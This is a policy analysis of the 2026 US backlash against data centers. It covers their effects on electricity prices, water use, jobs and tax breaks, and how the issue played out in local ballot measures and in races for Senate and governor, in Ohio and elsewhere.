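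Data centers may raise electricity costs even in Texas, where power is cheap. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled 371 projects announced there, which would draw 38,900 MW by 2030. In one representative case, the projects raised the residential cost of electricity by 1.64 cents per kWh. About 68% of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and 32% from transmission charges.

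The next table converts these estimates into annual dollar amounts for a household that uses 10,800 kWh a year, about the national average. It assumes that utilities pass on wholesale increases in full.

| Estimate | Place and time | Change in price | Added to yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | United States, late 2025 | $0.50–$2.00 per 1,000 kWh | $5–$22 |
| Kay and colleagues | Virginia and the Carolinas, through late 2025 | $5 per 1,000 kWh | $54 |
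| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, 2030 | 1.64 cents per kWh | $177 |
| Zhou and colleagues, with new gas plants near the data centers | Texas, 2030 | 0.92 cents per kWh | $99 |

Households in PJM pay for the increase in capacity prices on top of any rise in the hourly price. Wholesale power there cost a total of $67 billion in 2025, 54% more than in 2024, according to Utility Dive, though data centers did not cause all of that increase.

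The Rutgers Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not. Yet." That is fair for the country as a whole but understates data centers' effect on bills in PJM.

### Whether rising bills explain the vote

If the jump in PJM's prices had caused the vote, the limit side should have done much better inside PJM than outside it. Ten states voted in November. Ohio, New Jersey and northern Illinois are in PJM, while Maine, Kansas, California, Nevada, Florida, Wisconsin and North Dakota are outside it.

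Those seven states had 12 of the 41 measures. Supporters of limits won 11 of those 12, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. They also won all six votes held before November, none of which were in PJM's territory. In Morgan County, Illinois, which is outside PJM's part of the state, 88% of voters opposed data centers, a larger share than in any of the Ohio towns whose margins appear above.

The locations of the votes are weak evidence that high capacity prices helped the limit side. Its only losses of the year, in Harwood in November and in Clarksville, Arkansas, on December 1, were outside PJM, which fits that explanation, but two towns are very weak evidence, and in both the data center was already under construction. Ohio's 21 measures don't show much either, since many proposed data centers and a workable petition process can also lead to many votes.

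So PJM's price jump wasn't necessary for a town to vote for limits. It may have added votes in Ohio, but the returns don't show how many. A better test would compare Illinois towns on both sides of the PJM boundary, since all voted on advisory questions under the same state government.

Bills could still have influenced votes outside PJM, because voters respond to what they believe and expect. California's average electricity prices rose by nearly 40% from 2021 to 2024, which Watten and colleagues attribute largely to wildfire costs. Kay and colleagues find that data centers added less than 75 cents per 1,000 kWh there, or about $8 a year for the household in the table. A voter in Alhambra could have noticed that bills had risen sharply and wrongly assumed that data centers were the main cause. Heatmap Pro polls found that the share of people who blame data centers for higher prices rose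 from 28% in the summer of 2025 to 53% a year later, according to Energy Analytics' *Rising Electricity Rates*.

Others may have been voting to prevent future increases, which would be reasonable given the projections. But the 250 MW data center in Trenton, Ohio, would add less than 0.2% to PJM's peak demand, so a ban in one town would do little to limit bills there unless many other towns passed one too.

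This makes it likely that something else carried many of the votes, or at least that bills were one grievance among several.

### Remedies with support from both parties

Most of the remedies politicians favor would make data centers pay the costs they create. The most common is a large-load tariff, a separate set of rates and contract terms for very large customers. It may require a data center to pay for its own connection, sign a contract of more than ten years, pay a minimum amount each month even if it uses little power, and pay a fee if it leaves early. These terms let a utility that builds a $50 million line for a data center recover the money even if the data center closes.

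Beer and colleagues count at least 38 such tariffs since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026. States as politically different as Kansas and Delaware have sought such commitments. Beer and colleagues report finding no quantitative evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers, but they call the future risk real.

A large-load tariff works well for covering the cost of a line or substation that a utility builds for one customer. It does much less to protect other customers from increases in the market price, which rises for everyone when supplies are tight. In the Texas projection, more than two-thirds of the increase came through wholesale prices, so other customers there could still bear most of the higher cost even if a data center paid for every line it needed.

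The U.S. House passed a bill on data centers and power costs on September 16, 2026, by 417 votes to 3. The bill would require state regulators to consider a standard under which utilities charge data centers the full cost of the new power and transmission the centers need, according to ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026). Regulators could still reject the standard, because federal law does not let Congress force rate-setting rules on them, according to Gold's *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs* (2026). The sponsors, Colorado Republican Gabe Evans and Florida Democrat Kathy Castor, were both in competitive races, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

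The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterms (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). The lopsided vote shows that members of both parties wanted to be on record against higher electricity bills. The vote is weaker evidence that they agree on what to do, because the bill requires so little.

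In February, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act. The bill would apply to data centers of 20 MW or more. Starting 180 days after it became law, new data centers of that size would have to get all their power, including backup power, from sources separate from the grid.

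Under the bill, existing data centers could stay on the grid for up to ten years, but only if they were certified each year as not raising other customers' rates. A company whose data center did raise rates could still qualify by paying to offset the increase. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill would also make companies disclose land purchases and utility deals, which addresses the complaints about secrecy. Hawley wanted to write into law President Trump's promise that data centers would not raise people's bills, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

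The GRID Act directly addresses the problem that large-load tariffs miss, because a data center off the grid does not bid up the grid's prices. But such a data center pays none of the grid's fixed costs, so other customers would lose the savings a large new buyer might bring. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest a middle course, which is to build gas plants near data centers and keep both on the grid. In their model, this cut the increase in household costs by 44%.

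The parties agree less often in Congress than these two bills suggest. Tiber Creek Group's *Spotlight BYOG* (2026) summarized four bills on the subject in March and listed only the GRID Act as bipartisan. The other three had only Democratic sponsors.

PJM's market monitor estimated that a price cap reduced costs to customers by $13.1 billion in its first two auctions, Utility Dive reported. The cap grew out of an agreement with Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, and PJM later coordinated with the governors of all 13 of its states, including Republicans, on a cap and floor covering four auctions, according to the American Public Power Association. But a cap also reduces what investors can earn from a new power plant, and the region already has too few plants.

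In March 2026 seven technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay their own way. The industry group NetChoice describes the pledge as an assurance that data centers will not raise consumers' bills, and cites Watten and colleagues' study as support. But that study covers years when power was easier to supply, and a company cannot keep other consumers' bills from rising just by paying its own. It would also have to add enough new supply to hold down the price for everyone else.

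Neighbors may object to new power plants as well as to data centers. Upper Sandusky banned data centers within months of a proposal for a gas plant to power one.

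## Water, jobs and tax breaks: what the records show

Opponents of data centers also complain about water, jobs and tax breaks, and the records support these complaints to different degrees. Depending on its cooling system, a large data center may use as much water as thousands of households or as little as a few dozen. It employs few people for the money invested, and it often gets a large tax break. The evidence of agreement across party lines is clearest for tax breaks, because voters in Perry, Ohio, decided a measure on them in November.

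### How cooling uses water

Nearly all the electricity a data center's computers use turns into heat. With evaporative cooling, warm water from the building runs through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and has to be replaced, and the rest returns cooler. Each gallon that evaporates carries off about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center that drew 100 MW around the clock and cooled itself only this way would evaporate about 1 million gallons a day. Many data centers evaporate water only in hot weather, so they use less over a year. In Grove City, Ohio, one of the thresholds for a public vote is half a million gallons a day, enough to supply about 1,700 households at 300 gallons each.

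A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes. Fans pass the heat to the outside air, with help from refrigeration machines on hot days. The system needs little water after it is first filled, but it uses more electricity. An extra 10 MW of demand would add up to 88 million kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as 8,000 homes use. A power plant may evaporate water to generate that electricity. A town that requires closed-loop cooling therefore protects its own wells but adds to demand on the grid, which can raise electricity costs.

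### A small national share and a large local one

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used about 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023, and that power plants used about 211 billion more to supply them with electricity. The direct use equals that of about 155,000 households, or roughly one in 850. The laboratory expected hyperscale data centers alone to use 16 to 33 billion gallons a year by 2028.

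Data centers use little water nationally compared with farms and golf courses, so some critics, such as the writer Andy Masley, think the fear about water is exaggerated. But a town draws on a particular river or aquifer, and a data center can take a large share of it. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used about 355 million gallons in 2021, which is as much as 3,200 households use and more than a quarter of all the water used in the city. The city went to court to keep Google's water use secret, then released the records in 2022.

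### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a $165 billion campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The state is in a severe drought. Weissert and Bryan reported that its largest reservoir was at 1.3% of capacity in August 2026 and that large stretches of the Rio Grande had dried up. New Mexico also has to deliver more water to Texas under a recent legal settlement.

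The campus will use closed-loop cooling. Oracle also changed its planned power source from gas turbines to fuel cells, which need far less water, according to Michigan Public (2026). The table compares published water figures. Only the first comes from well records, and the others are promises or estimates.

| Water | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pumped for construction, April to August 20, 2026 | 103 million gallons | Center for Biological Diversity, from state records |
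| First fill of the cooling system, 2025 estimate | 10 million gallons | Deceleration, from the developers |
| First fill of the cooling system, 2026 estimate | 2.5 million gallons | Oracle |
| Average use in operation | 20,000 gallons a day (7.3 million a year) | Deceleration, from the developers |
| Maximum use in operation | 60,000 gallons a day (21.9 million a year) | Deceleration, from the developers |

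At the maximum rate, the campus would use as much water as 200 households. The county's agreements with the developers include this limit, according to *Project Jupiter's big promises are legally binding* (2025). An acre of mature pecan trees in the area needs very roughly 1.3 million gallons a year, so the campus would use at most about as much water as 17 acres of pecans. Oracle's *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026) adds that the well water for its systems is unfit to drink. If these limits hold, the operating campus will be a small user of water even by local standards.

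Construction has used much more water. Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Supreme Court Asked to Stop Illegal Water Use* (2026) reports 103 million gallons. That would supply the finished campus for 14 years at its average rate, and pumping it in under five months took at least 700,000 gallons a day. The figures in Deceleration's *OpenAI, Oracle to power massive $165B Project Jupiter data center campus* cover only filling and running the system, so they gave residents no reason to expect pumping on that scale.

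Oracle has offered to install sensors that help farmers irrigate more efficiently, and estimates that the sensors would eventually save 21 million gallons a year. That would offset nearly all of the campus's maximum use in operation, but making up for the water pumped by August 20 would take about five years of such savings.

The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, asked the state's Supreme Court in August to stop the pumping. It argued that the state had approved the well without the public notice and hearing the law requires. The court suspended use of the well within days, but on September 17 it unanimously rejected challenges from two environmental groups, according to KUNM's *FRI* (2026). Kinsey (2026) reported in *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* that the project had regained access to groundwater.

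### Who worries about water

Doña Ana County shows how water can unite people who otherwise disagree. On the left, the environmental group wanted the state to follow its water law. Daisy Maldonado, director of the community organization Empowerment Congress, told legislators that mostly Latino, working-class towns near the site already lacked secure water (Maldonado, in *Project Jupiter*). On the right, the Republican county commission candidate Samantha Barncastle Salopek spoke for farmers and ranchers worried about their water rights. She told Weissert and Bryan that in a fight over the last of the water, "those big companies are going to win".

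State Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, a Democrat, shared Barncastle Salopek's complaint about the lack of information, objecting that the county commission had voted on the project less than a month after the public learned of it. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, describes similar alliances elsewhere between conservative farmers and ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups.

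Ohio and Illinois, which are not dry states, held 28 of November's 41 votes, and New Mexico held none. In Gallup's April survey, 18% of opponents mentioned water as a reason. Residents of a wet state can still worry about a particular well, but towns clearly did not need a water shortage to vote for limits.

### How many people a data center employs

Building a data center takes many more workers than running one. In 2024 Virginia's legislative audit commission, known as JLARC, found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center had about 1,500 workers on site at the peak of construction. Once operating, the data center employed about 50 full-time workers, around half of them contractors.

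In Perry, the California company Province Group has proposed six buildings of about that size. Based on JLARC's figure, they would provide about 300 permanent jobs. Mayor James Gessic expected 200 to 300, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Crowd packs Perry Village hall to protest data-center project*. The table compares Perry with other projects.

| Project | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
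| Perry, Ohio, village's 2026 estimate | 350 | 200 |
| Project Jupiter, 2025 announcement | More than 2,500 | At least 750 |
| Project Jupiter, Oracle's 2026 estimate | More than 7,000 | 1,500 |
| Cassville area, Wisconsin, failed proposal | – | 50 |
| Council Bluffs, Iowa, built decades ago | – | About 60 |

Only the Council Bluffs figure is a count of current workers. Mike Gage, the Nebraska union leader, gave it as evidence that data centers provide lasting jobs. The job estimates for Project Jupiter doubled in less than a year between Converge Digest's *Project Jupiter envisions a massive data center complex* and the figures Oracle gave Weissert and Bryan, though the two may be based on different definitions of a job. Even with 1,500 permanent jobs, the investment would be $110 million per job. Most of the money in an AI data center goes into equipment.

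Local officials often also count the jobs a data center supports at other businesses. Perry Village (2025) claimed that each job in a large data center typically supports four to six more in the region. With 200 jobs on site, that would be 800 to 1,200 more. Many of these would be outside Perry, and such multipliers depend heavily on what share of its money the data center spends nearby.

A small workforce can also be an attraction. Gessic liked the project partly because it would bring much less traffic than a factory. "It's just computers in a building," he told News 5 Cleveland.

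### The unions' case

Building trades unions reply that critics undervalue construction work because it is temporary. Electricians expect each job to end, but a region that keeps building data centers can keep them employed for years. Levy reports that national union leaders say their membership is growing faster than ever, and that locals are expanding their training centers. Union members also defend projects at crowded council meetings, which executives rarely do.

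In Virginia, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers lobbied the legislature to protect the data center industry. "If we lose it, our economy is going to take a very big hit," said Dorian Hargrave, an electrical worker (Diaz and Levy, 2026, *Virginia's starting to question whether its giant tax breaks for data centers*). In Nebraska, Heather McKenzie, who works in labor relations, hoped data centers would keep more skilled young people from leaving.

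The unions are right that this work is valuable, but its benefits are spread across a region. Construction workers may commute from an hour away, while the people who vote on a measure live beside the finished building. This helps explain why strong union support did not win many local votes.

The unions usually support Democrats, but on this issue they agree with President Trump, who says of data centers that "the jobs are enormous". On the left, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Local Interventions* that many of the promised jobs are temporary or low-paid subcontracted positions. Critics on the right more often object to what a town gives up for the jobs. Judy Stroy, the Nebraska farmer, worried about the farmland "getting gobbled up every year". In Gallup's survey, jobs were mentioned mainly by people who favored a local data center, so jobs are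 better understood as a benefit that failed to persuade most voters than as a major cause of the opposition.

### Fear that AI will take jobs

Some opponents worry more about the jobs a data center's computers might replace than about how few people it employs. John Bell, who protested in Perry, called AI "a toaster with delusions of intelligence" and objected that it was taking work from artists and people in data jobs. Kardal Coleman, the Democratic chair in Dallas County, Texas, said data centers were "replacing our jobs".

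The surveys suggest that this fear added to the opposition, but they cannot show by how much. In POLITICO's January poll, job losses were the top drawback only among the youngest adults. The opponents who cited AI itself in Gallup's survey may have been worried about privacy or safety, or may have disliked the companies. No poll separates people who voted for limits because they feared for their jobs from those who had other reasons.

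A local ban also does little for someone with this fear, since a company can run the same AI model from another state. Such a voter may still have wanted to protest. That would fit the National Security Institute's experiment, in which people judged a proposed data center largely by what they thought of the AI industry.

### What a state gives up

States and towns give data centers several kinds of tax breaks. One is a sales-tax exemption on servers and other equipment. At a rate of 5.3%, it saves a company $53 million on every $1 billion of equipment. The company saves again each time it replaces its servers, so the cost to the state continues long after construction.

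Virginia's sales tax exemption is the best known. In early 2026 the state expected it to cost $1.6 billion a year, which implies about $30 billion of untaxed purchases at the minimum rate of 5.3%. Texas loses more than $1 billion a year to its exemption, according to Levy.

Virginia's Senate voted to end the exemption, with all 21 Democrats and seven of the 19 Republicans in favor. House Democrats wanted to keep it, and Governor Abigail Spanberger, also a Democrat, was wary of breaking a commitment to companies that had already invested. Senator L. Louise Lucas, the Democrat who proposed the repeal, asked what spending opponents of repeal would cut instead, and listed childcare and raises for teachers among the options.

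Republican senators disagreed about whether the exemption was necessary. Mark Obenshain accused opponents of data centers of wanting to build "Absolutely Nothing Anywhere Near Anything", and the industry warned that repeal would effectively halt investment. Richard Stuart thought repeal "ain't going to slow this train down one iota". The state is giving away $1.6 billion a year if companies would build in Virginia without the exemption, but if they would leave, repeal would raise much less than that and local governments would lose property tax too. By September Virginia had enacted a new tax on energy consumption, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Miller (2026) in *Roundup*.

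People in both parties oppose these exemptions, but for different reasons. Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, called her state's exemption a "corporate handout", and the AI Now Institute argues that such breaks take money from public schools. Conservatives can object to government favoring one industry while everyone else pays the full rate. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, has promised to try to end his state's exemption, though he presents this as part of a wider effort to regulate data centers.

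### Property taxes, and the cost of a job in Perry

Local governments can give a property-tax abatement, which reduces the tax on a new building for a set number of years. The company may make smaller payments in lieu of taxes. Industrial revenue bonds can have a similar effect. STACK Infrastructure's *Project Jupiter Investing in Doña Ana's Future* (2025) says that the county's bonds lower certain taxes while the developer funds the whole project, so the county takes on no debt and spends no taxpayer money. The public cost is the tax the county doesn't collect. In return, the developers promised the county more than $300 million in payments.

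A data center that pays its taxes in full can bring in a lot of money for local government. JLARC found that data centers supplied 31% of local revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, which taxes the computers as well as the buildings. Ohio does not tax most business equipment, but the taxes on the buildings alone would be valuable to a small town.

In April 2026, Perry Village's *Perry Technology Park Is an Investment in Perry's Future* (2026) projected $326.3 million in property tax over 31 years, assuming a 75% abatement on each building for 15 years. If the full tax stayed the same every year, the village and other local bodies would collect a quarter of it for 15 years and all of it for 16, or 19.75 years of full tax in total. The full tax would therefore be about $16.5 million a year. Perry Village (2025) had earlier estimated almost the same amount for its own share of a $1 billion project.

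The abatement would be worth 75% of $16.5 million a year for 15 years, or about $186 million. That is $930,000 for each of the 200 permanent jobs. The land would stay fully taxed, and the developer would make about $10.6 million in other payments, so the net cost is closer to $850,000 per job, or about $570,000 if there were 300 jobs. These figures exclude any exemption from state sales tax.

This is the cost compared with a data center built without a tax break. The village compares the reduced payments with the revenue from an empty site. It had tried for years to sell the land, a former nursery, and was collecting no tax on it, so by that measure even the reduced payments are a large gain. But the village's figures do not show whether Province Group would have built for a smaller abatement.

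The abatement also changes who gets the money. The village government would receive about 3% of the property tax, while the schools would receive nearly half. The schools would therefore bear about $88 million of the abatement's cost, and the village had not yet settled what the developer would pay them in return. The village could choose how to use the developer's other payments. The first $2.7 million included three years of free trash collection, a police cruiser, and $36,000 each for the band boosters and youth wrestling. In its presentation, the village lists keeping more money local, instead of sending it to the county, as an advantage of these payments.

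### What Perry's voters asked for

In November, Perry's voters approved an initiative that requires a data center that accepts tax incentives to take out a bond backing its promises of local tax revenue. The Van Wert Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026) compares the bond to an insurance policy. For example, if a company promised $1 million a year and delivered $600,000, such a bond could cover the missing $400,000.

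More than 87% of voters approved a village initiative in Lake County, Ohio. The county's official list of ballot issues (2026) describes it only as an amendment to a chapter of the village code and doesn't mention data centers. Measures that did not name data centers usually did worse than those that did, so the campaign had probably made the subject clear before people voted.

A margin that wide almost certainly required majorities of both Trump voters and other voters. The measure still lets the village grant a tax abatement, so a resident who welcomed the data center could have voted for the measure to protect the schools. Others may have hoped that the cost of a bond would drive the developer away. At an April council meeting, residents complained about secrecy and the project's effect on school finances, and Nick McNamee said the issue was "whether the people who live here still have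 a real voice".

Angela Huffman farms near Upper Sandusky, Ohio, and runs Farm Action, a group that opposes corporate concentration in agriculture. She first took up data centers because of their effect on farmland. She told the Van Wert Independent that tax abatements and weak local protections favored big technology companies "at the expense of Ohio", an argument that could appeal to either party. She thought fairer terms from the start would have reduced the opposition.

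### Whether money changes votes

Trenton, Ohio, gives reason to doubt that better terms would have been enough. WYSO (2026) reported that the data center there would pay the city and its schools about $1.3 million a year in property tax during its tax abatement, and about $4.9 million a year afterward. A resident asked why the city would give a tax break to a project whose main appeal was the money it would bring in. Mayor Ryan Perry replied that the company wouldn't come without one.

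In October, a month before the vote on limiting new data centers, Trenton's council considered financial benefits for residents that would take effect only if the measure failed (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton Council proposes tax cuts if ballot measure to ban data centers*). Knobel reported that the limit still passed by 80% to 20%. Residents may have distrusted the offer or thought it too small.

Elsewhere, officials have tried to make the benefits more certain. The Democratic governors of Pennsylvania, Illinois and Michigan have called for community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer commits to terms such as local hiring and pollution limits. Meagan Niebler, of the nonprofit law firm Fair Shake Environmental Legal Services, told POLITICO that more communities wanted to stop data centers entirely than to reach a deal. The AI Now Institute warns that an agreement can divide opponents,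 because a few residents may accept concessions that the rest never agreed to. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, the main exception to the pattern in Trenton, upheld a deal with payments in place of taxes, but construction had already begun.

Some developers have gone ahead with a smaller tax break than they asked for, or none. Google dropped its request for an $80 million break in Minnesota and still won approval to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote*. *Massive data center wins local tax break* (Gardner, 2026) reports that a developer in Saline Township, Michigan, asked for a $147 million break and got about a ninth of that. These cases weaken the argument that a company will always leave if a town refuses its terms, although a developer that already has land and permits has more reason to stay than one still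 choosing a site.

Indianapolis officials treated two similar tax break requests differently within two months. In September, the city's development commission granted a $4.3 billion project tax breaks worth more than $240 million (Cassel (2026), in *City approves $240 million tax break*). On November 9, six days after the election, a committee recommended against about $113 million in tax breaks for a $1.8 billion campus on the east side (Weddle (2026), in *Committee recommends no tax break for controversial Indianapolis data center*). Both requests were for about 6% of the planned investment, so the size of the break is unlikely to explain the difference. The east side project had drawn protests since at least July.

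## Candidates and officials: who acted on the issue and who gained

For years, governors in both parties competed to attract data centers. In 2026 many of them changed course, joining critics from both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had called for a national moratorium in December 2025. That month Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed letting local governments reject large data centers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, later proposed taking new ones off the grid.

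President Trump remained the most prominent supporter of data centers. In August he posted that communities should refuse them only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, sided with Trump and opposed a yearlong moratorium, Desjardins and Anderson reported for PBS NewsHour. Some Democrats also supported data centers. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, and Trump both backed the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Saline Township, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*.

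Other governors retreated over the summer. New York's Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in July. Texas's Greg Abbott, a Republican who had once called his state "the epicenter of AI development", paused construction in August. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro, a Democrat who had courted developers for years, imposed new rules the same month, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*.

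Members of Congress were more divided by party on data centers than voters were. Newsweek rated each member on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), using their votes and public statements. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, although the parties were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Among voters, majorities of both parties opposed having a data center nearby. The comparison is imperfect because a member can support the national build-out without wanting a data center in a particular town. The ratings also rely on past records, so they miss some members who changed position late.

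In Maine the disagreement was among Democrats. They controlled the legislature that passed a statewide moratorium, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it to protect the project at the closed paper mill. Mills accepted the case for a moratorium in general, so her veto is poor evidence of enthusiasm for data centers. It does show a problem with statewide halts, which also stop projects that the neighbors want. In November, the side favoring limits won all four of the local votes that Ballotpedia counted in Maine.

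### Brown against Husted in Ohio

The candidates in Ohio's Senate race were clearly divided over data centers. Jon Husted, the Republican incumbent, had spent years as lieutenant governor recruiting data centers. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who lost Ohio's other Senate seat in 2024, spent millions on summer ads calling Husted "the face of data centers", Axios reported. In another ad, about a huge data center under construction in Wood County, Brown claimed that Husted "gave away $2.5 billion" to out-of-state corporations and billionaires.

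Husted sponsored a bill to keep households and small businesses from paying for data centers' grid upgrades, but it did not pass. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee privately warned AI companies that his defeat could weaken support for data centers nationwide.

The two sides in Ohio's Senate race and their allies spent more than $500 million (Salem News, *Sherrod Brown flips Senate seat in Ohio for Democrats*, 2026). Stevenson's *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances* (2026) reported that Brown led 48.5% to 46.6% when CNN called the race with 88% of the estimated vote counted. Brown told supporters that night, "I do not work for data centers."

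With a margin that small, data centers could have decided the race. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so only about one voter in a hundred had to switch from Husted to Brown over the issue. But Brown's other attacks, over Husted's ties to a statehouse bribery scandal and donations from Les Wexner, the billionaire who once employed Jeffrey Epstein, could also have moved that many voters. So could tariffs and the rise in fuel prices during the war with Iran. Before the election, the political scientist David Niven told Stevenson that the biggest factor was the fall in Trump's popularity.

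Brown was also an unusually strong candidate. In 2024 he lost by only 3.6 points while Trump carried Ohio by 11.2. His lead on election night in 2026 was a 5.5-point shift in the margin from 2024, which a midterm under an unpopular president could produce even if the data center issue had no effect.

### Races in which both candidates wanted limits

Both nominees for governor of Ohio endorsed a moratorium on data centers. Amy Acton, the Democrat, proposed a "conditional moratorium" in July while arguing that Ohio could not trust Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican, to protect communities from "his fellow big-tech billionaires". In August, Ramaswamy called for a halt until the state passed new legislation, according to MPR News' *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). He also wanted data center companies to pay the power bills of people who live nearby.

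KSL's *Democrat Amy Acton defeats Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio governor's race* reported that Acton won despite more than $100 million in spending against her. *Amy Acton beats Vivek Ramaswamy, defying GOP attack ad* (Skinner, 2026) reported that she led 50.7% to 46% with 81% of votes counted.

Acton led by 4.7 points and Brown by 1.9. Brown's opponent had the clearer record of supporting data centers, so if the issue had won Democrats many votes, Brown might have been expected to do better than Acton. The comparison is rough, because both counts were incomplete and the candidates differed in other ways. Ramaswamy had angered people in both parties with a late ad in which Acton's estranged mother disputed her daughter's account of her childhood.

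In at least three other races for governor, both nominees also presented themselves as critics of data centers.

| State | Democrat | Republican | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Acton proposed a conditional moratorium | Ramaswamy proposed a moratorium until new legislation passed | Acton |
| Texas | Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium until the legislature could act | Abbott paused construction and promised to end tax breaks | Hinojosa |
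| Wisconsin | David Crowley came to support a moratorium after opposing one | Tom Tiffany attacked Crowley over data centers | Crowley |
| Pennsylvania | Shapiro imposed new rules | Stacy Garrity attacked Shapiro for welcoming developers | Shapiro |

In Texas, Hinojosa called on Abbott to impose a moratorium, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). When Abbott later moved much of the way toward Hinojosa's position, Hinojosa dismissed the shift as an election ploy.

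Tiffany is the clearest case of a Republican who ran against data centers and lost. A close Trump ally, he ran ads attacking "data center David Crowley". In another ad, he promised to protect farms from data center bulldozers, according to Il Foglio's *Hated big tech* (2026). Under this pressure, Crowley endorsed a moratorium and the repeal of the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Crowley won even though he had been slower to turn against data centers.

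Democrats won all four races, including the two in which the Republican accused the Democrat of being too friendly to developers. The simplest explanation is that other issues decided these elections. Alternatively, data centers may have mattered, but voters didn't believe the Republicans, whose party many people saw as more eager to build them.

### What the primaries add

In one way, a primary tests the issue better than a general election does, because a swing toward Democrats cannot explain why one Democrat beats another.

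In Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, Abdul El-Sayed supported moratoriums on data centers and Representative Haley Stevens did not. El-Sayed held a rally in front of the Saline Township site two months after construction began. Technology companies and utilities backed Stevens, according to Inside Climate News. El-Sayed won narrowly, but MPR News noted that data centers were not the main issue in his campaign. He also attacked the influence of money in politics, and voters could have chosen him for that reason. The candidates differed less on data centers in the general election because the Republican nominee, Mike Rogers, endorsed a one-year moratorium in August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

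Inside Climate News counted at least 14 data center critics who beat data center supporters in Michigan's Democratic and Republican primaries. That count is hard to interpret without the number of critics who lost. One of the winners was Steve Carra, a Republican state representative who won despite nearly $300,000 in spending against him by groups tied to the utility Consumers Energy. In Wisconsin, Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who called for a full moratorium, led in polls shortly before the Democratic primary for governor but lost to Crowley, who had at first opposed a moratorium.

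The Republican primary for Wyoming's open House seat is stronger evidence about Trump's voters. Chuck Gray won it after running ads that promised to "stop data centers", and he called for a federal ban. Gray was already Wyoming's secretary of state, so he had other advantages. But opposing one of the president's main projects didn't prevent him from winning the nomination in a state where Trump won more than 70% of the vote in 2024.

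### Was the backlash "anti-Trump" or "anti-tech"?

After the election, the technology industry argued that voters had rejected the president, not tech products. Adam Kovacevich, head of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple helped establish, told Ars Technica: "Let's not confuse an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*).

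Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by November 5. They also won both chambers of Congress and at least five Republican-held governorships. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists the ordinary reasons to expect Democratic gains, including high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of a president's party. It adds that few people predicted the scale of the gains, which leaves room for other causes. But in such a wave, a Democrat who criticized data centers and won may well have won without mentioning them.

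Claims about individual victories have the same weakness. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner in 40 years, told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centers was critical. Both may be right, but Democrats won surprise victories in many places that night, and candidates are not neutral judges of why they won.

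Newsweek tried to test the connection more widely. Of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats it had recorded by the day after the election, 13 (87%) were rated as AI boosters. That isn't enough to show that their records lost them votes, because Republicans who won similar districts may have been boosters at the same rate. Gabe Evans of Colorado, who had sponsored the House bill on data centers' power costs, was among the 13.

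Democrats acted as though the issue would help them. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to the ad tracker AdImpact. If the two parties account for nearly all the spending, Democrats spent at least $285 million. Newsweek put spending on Democratic-aligned ads against data centers at only $140 million, perhaps because many ads that mention data centers mainly attack an opponent over something else.

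Kovacevich also argues that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data center bans won more often than those who supported them. But candidates take positions to suit their states. If ten Democrats in safe states opposed a ban and all won, while ten in Republican-leaning states supported one and six won, those who opposed a ban would have the higher success rate even if no one voted on the issue. Acton and Hinojosa, who both supported moratoriums, ran in states that Trump had carried.

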